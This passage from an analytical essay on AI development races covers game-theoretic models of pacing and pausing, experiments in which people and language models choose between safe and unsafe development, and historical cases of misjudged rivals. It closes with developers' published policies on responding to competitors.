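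If two firms agree to pace, the lag lets one of them go at full speed undetected until its first improved product appears. By then the cheat has a lead, which it keeps even if the other firm starts racing immediately. In the example, where the threshold rises at half of full speed, a two-year lag gives the cheat a one-year lead.

The next table shows the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium in that example.

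| Hazard rate above the threshold, per year | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| below 5% | none |
| 5.5% | 1.0 years |
| 6% | 2.1 years |
| 8% | 8.2 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

A firm gains from even a short period of undetected cheating when racing is only slightly worse than pacing, but it would not want to race, even if nobody could see it, when racing is very dangerous.

Firms may therefore benefit from committing to reveal their progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators who work within the firm, such as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Racing to Ruin*, faster detection can prevent firms from stopping because each waits for proof that the other has stopped. Here both firms begin by pacing and know each other's incentives, so faster detection only makes cheating less profitable.

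With this kind of hidden progress, the leader can't see the rival's position, but luck plays no part in the rival's research. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a firm's effort determines its progress exactly, so a sudden jump in a rival's capability proves that it raced in secret. With a dark horse, a jump might be an honest breakthrough, so a leader that responded to every jump by racing would sometimes end a sound agreement by mistake.

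In the example with a hazard of 8 percent, suppose false alarms end the agreement at a rate of 5 percent a year and both firms then race. The value of pacing falls from 10 to about 9.2 years of current profit, which is still more than the 7.7 from racing. An evaluator who could tell luck from cheating would make pacing more valuable.

### Should the trailing rival pause first?

*Pause from behind losing heroically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the trailing competitor, rather than the leader, should pause first. In its scenario, two competitors race to build superintelligence, and whoever finishes first either gains control of the world or loses control of its AI, which then kills everyone. Pausing before the finish makes loss of control less likely.

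The argument has four premises about the trailing competitor:

1. It cannot finish first if both sides continue at their current speeds.
2. The leader will not slow down enough out of caution to be overtaken.
3. The trailing competitor would rather survive under a victorious leader than have an AI take over, so its enmity is below 1.
4. There is no worthwhile second prize, because the first to finish controls everything.

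If all four hold, the trailing competitor will lose whatever it does. Racing only gives the leader a reason to hurry, while pausing where the leader can see it may give the leader time to make its technology safer. The competitor has reason to pause even if it doesn't expect the leader to respond, since any chance of a response is a gain. It also doesn't need to believe that the danger is great.

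The leader should then pause too if three further conditions hold: it will know if the rival resumes, it can stay ahead if both resume, and no new approach emerges during the pause that would let the rival catch up.

The first premise is the weakest for a dark horse, and the post acknowledges in a footnote that a competitor not far behind could catch up with some luck. We can calculate how much luck would defeat the argument. Suppose the leader's safety level is 0.7 if its rival races and averages 0.8 if the rival pauses, and the rival's own safety level would be 0.7. If the rival pauses, it gives up any chance of winning.

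| Rival's enmity | Pausing is better if the rival's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1.6% |

The steady rival and the dark horse from the first example were equally far behind on average, but their chances were about 2 and 31 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, the steady rival should pause and the dark horse should race. At 0.25 both should pause, and at 0.9 neither should. Luck also undermines the leader's reason to respond, because a paused rival that resumes might have the breakthrough the leader fears.

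The fourth premise matters too. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm earns profits even while it is behind, and the follower has a reason to keep racing. Closing the gap brings forward the time when both firms can pace together, and the leader is more willing to slow down when it has less time to wait for that benefit. The follower's racing is also harmless in this model until it overtakes the leader, because only the more advanced firm creates danger.

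*Pause from behind losing heroically* mostly withdrew the argument in an edit dated May 24, 2026, because progress near the finish may not be smooth enough for such a scenario and a short pause seems far from enough to make superintelligence safe. The second objection is about the size of the benefit. In the calculation, if a pause by the rival raised the leader's average safety only from 0.7 to 0.71, a rival with an enmity of 0.5 should pause only if its chance of winning were below 1.4 percent.

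If there are several trailing competitors, the post requires all of them to pause, which is harder to arrange. Gan models laboratories that start level and examines what happens if only one holds back. The others become more likely to win, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe and may slow down. But a laboratory whose chance of winning rises from a low level may also gain more from each extra month of speed.

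If one laboratory holds back slightly, the others slow down when the prize for winning is more than $N(N-2)$ times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, where $N$ is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories, the other always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is below this threshold, the others speed up, and if it is exactly at the threshold, they do not respond.

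## What experiments, sport and research contests show

The models assume that competitors can work out their best response to a rival. Experiments and records of real contests show how people actually respond, but most test only one step of the argument, such as whether people who fall behind cut back on safety.

### An AI race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests whether a competitor's position affects how much safety it gives up. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. Each round, both players simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

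The player who had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. In each round, the players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, and for a player who always chose Unsafe it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

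Progress did not depend on luck, and each player could see how far the other had got, so a single Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, that one round carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback, even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. But two players who both chose Unsafe every round could do very badly, as the middle columns of the next table show.

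| Maximum risk | Expected points each, both always Safe | Expected points each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

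Players in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often. This comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups, because these players took part at a different time and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. At a maximum of 10 percent, players also earn slightly more when both choose Unsafe than when both choose Safe.

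Fernández Domingos and Han's results about position and rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which they ran because their registered predictions had failed. The analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round on. The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals' choices. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of now choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round (a coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent.

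Being ahead reduced Unsafe play when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round (coefficient −0.296 per step of lead, p = 0.048). This effect was only just significant at the 0.05 level, and it was not significant in the version of the model that leaves out players' first-round choices (−0.238, p = 0.113). Adding up the fuller model's coefficients shows that being ahead increased Unsafe play after a player's own Unsafe choice.

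| Choices in the previous round | Effect of each step of lead on the log odds of choosing Unsafe | What one step does to a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| both Safe | −0.30 | falls to 43% |
| player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.08 | falls to 48% |
| player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.17 | rises to 54% |
| both Unsafe | +0.21 | rises to 55% |

When the model estimates one effect of position for all four situations, the effect is slightly positive but not significant at the 0.05 level. The estimate is likely positive because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so many leaders are people who would choose it in any position. The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is therefore weak. Even the response to the rival's choice is less certain than it first looks, because the coefficient falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in a registered analysis that gives each pair its own general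 level of Unsafe play.

A setback in the experiment harmed only the player who suffered it, so there was no shared disaster. This matters less for a purely selfish player. In the models with an enmity of 1, a loser gets nothing whether the rival's technology works or causes a disaster, and in the experiment a loser gets no part of the prize in either case. But players who care about harming others, or who would benefit from a rival's safe success, would have more reason to choose Safe if a disaster were shared.

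### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) worked with Fernández Domingos and Han to test language models in the same game. Seven models played two-player races against copies of themselves. The researchers compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the people in the original experiment. They also fitted a statistical model to each group's choices after the first round to see which feature of the race best predicted those choices.

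| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1–5 | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | lead or deficit |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | rival's previous choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | no dominant predictor |
| people | 56% | rival's previous choice |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | between 73% and 83% | rival's previous choice |
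| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | maximum risk |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but in different situations and perhaps for different reasons. Claude Opus 5 came closest to following a fixed rule, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. People also played in more varied ways. A clustering method found eleven common patterns of play across all the sequences. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

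In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was in front or tied for first, which is consistent with the fear of falling behind. When the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, the model instead chose Unsafe more often in front (63 percent) than in last place (50 percent). Pham and colleagues suspect the same selection effect as among people, since an agent that often chooses Unsafe tends to end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly varied with its position.

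The description of the executive had a far larger effect than position. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points across the models tested. A developer that wants such an agent to keep its safety margin under pressure would need to look at the agent's instructions first.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race. It calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison may be better at this, but an Unsafe choice by any of them could still be an arithmetic mistake rather than a response to a rival.

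### Who gambles, the leader or the rival?

Other studies examine risky choices of method that do not affect safety. They test whether trailing competitors choose methods with more variable results, as the theory of gambling from behind predicts, and whether leaders choose more predictable ones.

*Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) combines a theoretical model with a laboratory experiment in which two people chose at the same time between a safe strategy and a risky one. The model predicts that their choices depend on the size of the lead and on the correlation between the outcomes of their risky strategies. Subjects mostly acted as predicted.

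The more closely the results of two gambles are correlated, the less they tend to change the gap between leader and rival, which is also why a leading sailboat copies the moves of the boat behind. If the results are normally distributed with equal spread, and gambling doesn't change either side's average result, a leader that expects its rival to gamble should gamble too whenever the correlation is above one half.

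*Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reviews the evidence on leaders and followers, most of which fits the common view that followers take more risk. Fund managers with below-average results at mid-year made their portfolios riskier, and less able chicken farmers used methods with more variable results. But *Risk-Taking Behavior in Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Taylor, 2003) concludes that when fund managers compete with interim reviews, leaders take more risk and followers take less. Correlation may also explain this apparent exception.

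Suppose two managers can each hold cash or buy the same stock fund, which returns 5 points more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The leader is 5 points ahead. The rival can overtake only if the two hold different assets. If only the rival buys the fund, the rival overtakes half the time. If only the leader buys it, the rival overtakes 25 percent of the time, when the fund returns at least 5 points less than cash.

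As in Cabral's superconductor race, the leader and the rival each do best to choose at random. In equilibrium, the leader buys the fund 66 percent of the time and the rival 34 percent, because wrongly holding cash is more dangerous for the leader than wrongly buying the fund. The rival wins 17 percent of the time. A research leader would be in a similar position if its rival's long shot were a promising method that both could use, but Taylor's conclusion shouldn't apply when the leader can't copy the rival's method.

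Brookins and colleagues describe a laboratory investment experiment in which leaders moved towards assets with a small chance of a large loss, while followers preferred those with a small chance of a large gain. The pattern appeared even when pay did not depend on rank, which suggests that people gamble from behind partly because they dislike being behind, and not only for money.

Weightlifting gives a clean measure of risk-taking because competitors announce each weight before they try to lift it. They are more likely to fail at a heavier weight, but lifting it improves their rank. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied major powerlifting competitions between 1990 and 2006 and found that competitors just behind the leaders took more risk than either the leaders or those far behind. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a close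 rival is more likely to gamble than a distant one, which may have stopped trying to catch up.

Leaders sometimes take more risk when a rival threatens their place. Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, examined bench-press contests, with almost 176,000 lifters in the largest equipment class alone. Lifters tried heavier weights on their second and third attempts when a lower-ranked rival threatened them or when they could overtake a higher-ranked one. They succeeded slightly more often when threatened from below, perhaps because they were motivated to defend their rank, but less often when trying to overtake someone above.

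Weightlifting provides some of the more direct evidence that a threat from behind makes a competitor bolder. But lifters risk less by being bold than a technology leader whose failure could cause a disaster and lose it what it has won, because a lifter who fails keeps the result of an earlier successful lift.

### Fear of being beaten to a discovery

Research contests come closer to the decision of when to finish. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Several teams may be working on the same protein in secret, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. The scientists deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality such as resolution. Researchers can therefore test whether the threat of an unseen rival shortens a project and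 lowers its quality.

The database does not directly record researchers' fears, so Hill and Stein estimated how attractive each protein was. They used characteristics that a scientist would have known in advance to predict how often other papers would cite its structure. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure were about 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th, with a chance of roughly 10 percent instead of 6. Teams finished the structures of the more attractive proteins two and a half months sooner, or about 11 percent faster, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

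Attractive proteins might be harder to solve. To separate the effects of difficulty and haste, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose publicly funded mission is to deposit a wide range of structures. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other scientists, so they had much less reason to race. The quality of their work also fell as proteins became more attractive, but less steeply. If difficulty affects both kinds of team equally, the extra decline among other scientists is due to competition. On that assumption, competition shortens work on the attractive proteins by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

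A second analysis compared human proteins with others. Human proteins are more attractive to researchers because of their medical uses, and they were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race. That increase corresponds to about two months less work and a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in quality. The estimate is valid only if competition alone explains the difference in quality, which is hard to prove, although human proteins were no more complex than the others.

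The harm was expensive but mostly reversible. Later teams usually produced a better structure, but they almost always had to run a new experiment to do it. Hill and Stein estimate that, at $120,000 per repeated structure, these improvements have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. A careful first attempt would have been cheaper. If a technology caused a permanent disaster, however, no later team could repair the damage.

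Some of the fear of being beaten was unjustified. According to iSchools, an association of information schools, Hill and Stein surveyed 877 structural biologists, who put their chance of being beaten at 27 percent when it was 3 percent. The biologists also expected a beaten project to lose 59 percent of its citations, nearly three times the true loss. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost a race were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish.

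An error of that size could cause a leader to release much too early. Take the earlier example in which safety after $T$ years of testing is $1-e^{-T}$ and a rival's victory is worth nothing. If the two percentages were annual chances, a leader that believed the 27 percent figure would release after 1.4 years with a safety level of 0.76. A leader that knew the true figure would test for 3.5 years and reach 0.97. Correcting such a belief would improve safety more than any of the adjustments in the earlier tables for the shape of a rival's spread.

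*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) examined makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988. Firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to innovate, which counts against models in which a small head start makes every rival give up. The study doesn't establish that the trailing firms chose riskier methods, and an inferior disk drive put only its buyer's files at risk.

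### Changing only the rival's spread

A few of these studies come close to testing whether a rival with uncertain prospects gives a leader more reason to cut safety than a steady rival does. None tests this directly, because none widens the spread of a rival's possible results while holding the average fixed.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, registered as *Competition and Quality in Science* (2023). They asked scientists in several fields to imagine working on a project and randomly varied the chance that another team was working on it too. Scientists who thought the project very competitive said they would finish sooner and run fewer checks. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the protein data, although it records intentions rather than actions.

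Raising the chance that a rival exists raises the expected threat, but it also changes how much doubt there is about the rival. An experiment could partly separate these effects by comparing chances of 10, 50 and 90 percent. People who respond to doubt should hurry most at 50 percent, where doubt about whether there is a rival is greatest, while people who respond to the expected threat should hurry most at 90 percent.

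Nieken's 2010 tournament experiment is another partial test of the theory. Brookins and colleagues report that subjects tried less hard when luck had more effect on the results, as the theory predicts for equal competitors. But the subjects chose how much risk to take, so they partly controlled how much luck mattered. They also chose how much effort to make, not how much safety to give up.

Brookins and colleagues ran their own experiment, which is relevant to races where positions are hidden. Subjects saw 15 face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or green, and predicted which colour was more common. They could turn over more cards to be more certain, but this left them fewer resources for later predictions. This choice is a small-scale version of deciding how long to test a product. Some subjects earned money for their own score and others for beating their peers.

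Competition could make subjects more careful when they knew nothing about their peers, but it made them less careful when they saw both how many cards their peers turned over and how well they scored. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' argument that teams are safer when they don't know who is ahead. But subjects may simply have learned from the combined information that turning over fewer cards led to better scores. Seeing their peers' scores could also change what subjects thought of the average competitor and how sure they were of it.

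A cleaner experiment would have people race against a computer whose average score is the same in every group but whose spread differs. The earlier bell-curve calculation predicts that people with an average lead of 0.2 would cut safety at a spread of 0.3, but not at 0.1 or 0.8.

A new experiment would need higher stakes than the existing AI race experiment. At a spread of 0.3, choosing the best safety level instead of full safety raises the expected payoff by only about 1 percent of the prize. With a £2 prize, that is about 2 pence, and few people would notice a mistake. A closer race would help, since with a lead and a spread of 0.1 the best choice is worth nearly 10 pence.

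## Judging a rival that cannot be seen: history and AI developers

In most of the experiments, people knew the odds or could see how far their rival had got. A leader in a real race often knows neither. It can weigh each thing the rival might be doing by its likelihood, or prepare for the most dangerous rival it considers plausible.

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. As LSE's *Daniel Ellsberg* explains, it recommends multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option and picking the option with the highest total. A worst-case planner ignores the probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

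### Preparing for the worst plausible rival

Suppose a rival has dropped all its precautions, so its victory would certainly cause a disaster. The leader doesn't know whether this rival is 1 unit behind or only 0.2 units behind. Full safety again lowers performance by 1 unit, luck plays no part, and the leader wins ties. At full safety, the leader wins if the rival is 1 unit behind but loses if it is 0.2 units behind. At a safety level of 0.2, the leader wins in both cases but has an 80 percent chance of causing a disaster itself.

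| Chance that the rival is close | Leader's expected payoff at full safety | At a safety level of 0.2 | If it finds out before choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.992 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

A leader that plans for the worst case chooses a safety level of 0.2 in every row, because that guarantees a payoff of 0.2 while full safety guarantees nothing. It acts as if the close rival certainly exists, even when there is a 99 percent chance that it doesn't. The more possibilities the leader considers plausible, the closer the worst of them comes to a tie. If the worst plausible rival were only 0.01 behind, the leader would give up 99 percent of its safety. If the leader cannot rule out a rival that has drawn level, no safety level guarantees any payoff, so the worst-case rule cannot help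 it choose.

Planning for the average rival is also a mistake. When the two possibilities are equally likely, the average lead is 0.6. A leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would still lose to the close rival, and would be less safe than it could have been against the distant one. Its expected payoff would be 0.3, compared with 0.5 at full safety.

Learning the rival's position can be worth more to the leader than extra speed. When the rival is as likely to be close as not, learning its position before choosing a safety level raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. A faster research programme would have to improve the leader's performance by 0.4 units to produce the same gain. An improvement of less than 0.3 units would produce no gain, because the leader's best choice would still be full safety and a close rival would still win.

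How much the information is worth depends on how the leader would have acted without it. At a 1 percent chance of a close rival, the information adds only 0.002 to the payoff of a leader that weighs probabilities, but 0.79 to the payoff of one that plans for the worst case. The calculation assumes that the rival doesn't react, but the models of public and private information showed that a discovery both sides can see may also change the rival's behaviour.

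### When pessimism reduces effort

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that people treat risk, where they know the probabilities, differently from ambiguity, where they don't. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. *Contests with Ambiguity* (Kelsey and Melkonyan, 2018) applies this idea to competitors who don't know how hard their rivals will try.

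Each competitor in their model has a best guess about its rivals but doesn't fully trust it. It values an action at

$$(1-\delta)\,E + \delta\,[\alpha\,W + (1-\alpha)\,B]$$

where $E$ is the expected payoff according to the best guess, and $W$ and $B$ are the payoffs if the rivals do their worst and their best for the competitor. The weight $\delta$ measures distrust of the guess, and $\alpha$ measures pessimism. If both are 1, the competitor is a pure worst-case planner.

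Suppose two competitors spend money on a contest for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Without ambiguity, each spends 25. Now suppose each thinks the other might spend anything from 5 to 100. A competitor that plans only for the worst case assumes its rival will spend 100. Each extra unit it spends would then add less than a unit to its expected winnings, so it spends only the minimum of 5. A competitor that plans only for the best case assumes its rival will spend 5, and spends about 17. Kelsey and Melkonyan prove that when two competitors value the prize equally, ambiguity always makes both spend less.

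Fear of the worst case causes haste mainly when the worst rival looks beatable. The leader in the previous example cut its safety because doing so made it certain to beat the worst rival it considered. The pessimist in this contest cannot make sure it wins, and the rival it imagines is too strong for extra spending to make much difference. A pure worst-case planner spends the most, 25, when the worst rival it can imagine also spends 25.

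With more than two competitors, ambiguity can increase effort through optimism. Each competitor faces the combined spending of all the others, so it usually feels far behind. An optimist imagines that this total is low enough to make the contest close. In one of Kelsey and Melkonyan's examples, ambiguity raises spending with between 4 and 16 competitors if $\alpha$ is 0.1, and with between 5 and 9 if $\alpha$ is 0.4.

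*Contests with Ambiguous Prizes* (Deck, Hathaway and colleagues, 2025) found in a laboratory experiment that people invested significantly less when the prize was ambiguous than when it was risky. This supports the theory only indirectly, because the ambiguity was about the prize and not the rival.

Someone who benefits from a competitor's effort may want to keep that competitor uncertain about its opponent. *Ambiguous persuasion in contests* (Feng, 2024) studies an organiser who controls what a contestant who plans for the worst case learns about its opponent. The organiser does best either to create ambiguity or to reveal nothing, depending on the contestant's prior beliefs.

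### The German bomb

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the American bombs were due. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He had assumed that German physicists were as capable and well informed as the Americans. The warning also supported the faster American programme he already wanted.

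Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month, according to *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). His armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists working on the bomb expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. After the war, TIME reported testimony that leading German physicists had thought such weapons were a century away. The accounts disagree about what the Germans expected, but in both Germany was far from having a bomb.

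The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would require, and it could track Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, more easily than seemed likely if he were working on a major secret project.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in a January 1944 reply that a German bomb was unlikely. But he refused to accept this as final while reports of German uranium supplies and early scientific interest remained unexplained. Wellerstein observes that Groves was asking for proof of a negative.

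Finding no sign of a rival can greatly lower the probability that one exists. Suppose a serious German programme had seemed as likely as not, and Allied intelligence would have had a 90 percent chance of noticing one. Seeing nothing would have lowered the probability from 50 to 9 percent. In the earlier example, a leader that weighed probabilities would keep full safety at 9 percent, while a worst-case planner would change nothing until the probability reached zero.

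Wellerstein finds the change of mind in what officials told Congress. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, said the United States was probably in a race, but by June he described the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured laboratories in Europe, concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time". Groves seems to have remained unconvinced until the spring of 1945, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

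The American project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, left at the end of 1944 because the reason for his work was gone. He was the only scientist there to leave for that reason. The project's purpose shifted from deterring Germany to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition asking the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender.

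The fear of Germany affected restraint more clearly than it affected laboratory safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Teller urged a delay so that physicists could check his fear of igniting the atmosphere. The physicists did check it. The Bulletin's article argues that the greater harm was that nuclear weapons arrived earlier, since the Soviet Union copied American secrets to build its own. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of American national income.

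Preston (2017) attributes the Allied effort to uncertainty and fear of the worst case. As well as moving quickly, the Allies gathered intelligence and obstructed German research. This spying and sabotage could reduce the danger from Germany without making the American project less careful.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes this fear, drawing on the memoir of Ellsberg, the economist who had studied ambiguity. Ellsberg was an analyst at the time at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961, or perhaps as early as 1959 if they made a crash effort. That many missiles might have destroyed most American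 bombers on the ground.

Ellsberg wrote that a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. A declassified estimate from September 1961 gives 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, so the figure of four depends on his account. Both estimates are a small fraction of the earlier forecasts.

The forecasts were wrong mainly about what the Soviet Union would choose to do. It had the technology and could have built many more missiles, but it didn't, even though Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country, boasted that its factories were turning them out "like sausages". A country leading a race will easily believe a false boast like this if it assumes its rival is doing everything it can.

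The Bulletin's article argues that the American build-up hastened the arrival of a world in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. It says that officials sidelined the Army and Navy, which had doubted the gap. Belfield adds that the government classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret, which helped the myth persist. In October 1961 a senior defence official publicly revealed that the United States was ahead, but the missile build-up continued.

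Belfield gives two more examples of mistaken races. In the mid-1950s Americans estimated that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The Soviets had about 30 of the bombers in question in 1956 and produced only 93 in all.

In the other example, the Soviet Union wrongly assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, although President Nixon had already ended the American programme. Partly for that reason, it secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that an accident in the programme released anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 100 people. Of these cases, this one is closest to the danger in the models, because the supposed race led to work that could harm people far beyond the competitors.

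### Sputnik and the opposite mistake

Leaders can also underestimate a rival. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile, 15 months before the United States did. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite at about that time, but much of the public had assumed the Soviet Union was well behind. American analysts had expected the first Soviet nuclear test to take about a decade, but it came four years after the Second World War.

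The shock of Sputnik contributed to the later overestimate. Within five weeks, an official study known as the Gaither Report warned of a missile gap. The Soviet lead in testing rockets was real, but it was weak evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union would choose to build. The United States also responded by creating NASA and a new military research agency and by spending more on science education. A leader can improve its performance in these ways without reducing its safety margin.

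Commenters on Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a German victory would have been terrible enough to justify a large effort even if its probability was only moderate. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right at the time. Another reader pointed out that two chosen cases cannot establish whether governments usually overestimate their rivals, and Belfield replied that he had meant them as cautionary tales.

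Better intelligence helps whether leaders tend to overestimate or underestimate a rival, but its value depends on their willingness to act on what they learn. Both American programmes continued even though the German and Soviet threats turned out to be smaller than officials had feared. By then the programmes had staff, budgets and new purposes, which gave their supporters reasons to continue that had little to do with the original rival.

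### What AI developers say they will do about rivals

Such mistakes may be especially likely with AI. According to the Bulletin's article, the engineer Missy Cummings argues that a country can easily fake advances in AI and tempt others into costly imitation. Software is also harder to inspect than missiles.

Some AI developers have published rules about how they will respond to competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, allows OpenAI to lower its safeguard requirements for a particular kind of danger if another developer builds or releases a system that poses that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other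 developer's.

This rule applies only after a rival has acted. A dark horse with a 31 percent chance of a breakthrough would trigger it only if it achieved the breakthrough and its safeguards were inadequate. The stated reason is that OpenAI's own safeguards prevent less harm if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, rather than fear of losing.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers systems that a rival has developed as well as those it has released, but the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only releases. The difference matters for hidden rivals because outsiders can examine a released model much more easily than one inside a laboratory.

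Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One weakness is that the least safe competitor sets its lower limit. Suppose two developers follow this rule, each with a safety level of 0.9. Neither can cut safety first in response to the other. But if a third developer releases a dangerous system with a safety level of 0.2, the other two need only be more protective than that rival, so both could fall to just above 0.2. The condition about overall risk would then have to prevent most of the cut.

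OpenAI may soon change the wording. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, but on September 1 it was still classifying its models under the existing thresholds.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to pause development if safety measures did not keep pace, according to Futures Garden's *The AI Race*. The company can still pause but is no longer bound to. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". His argument rests on rivals' general progress rather than any particular release. It would apply even if every competitor were perfectly predictable, so it concerns the rivals' average position more than their spread.

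OpenAI's 2018 charter says that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If the hazard rate is constant, it would have to be at least 35 percent a year to meet that condition.

| Statement | What the developer may do | What it responds to |
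|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | lower its safeguards, within limits | a confirmed dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic's 2026 revision | continue when it would once have had to pause | the general progress of competitors |
| OpenAI's charter | stop competing and help the rival | a high probability that a trusted rival will soon succeed |

The promise in OpenAI's charter fits the earlier finding that a leader has little reason to race a careful rival when enmity is near 0. But the rival's chance of success is hard to judge. A dark horse might have less than an even chance until the week it succeeds, in which case OpenAI would have kept competing to the end.

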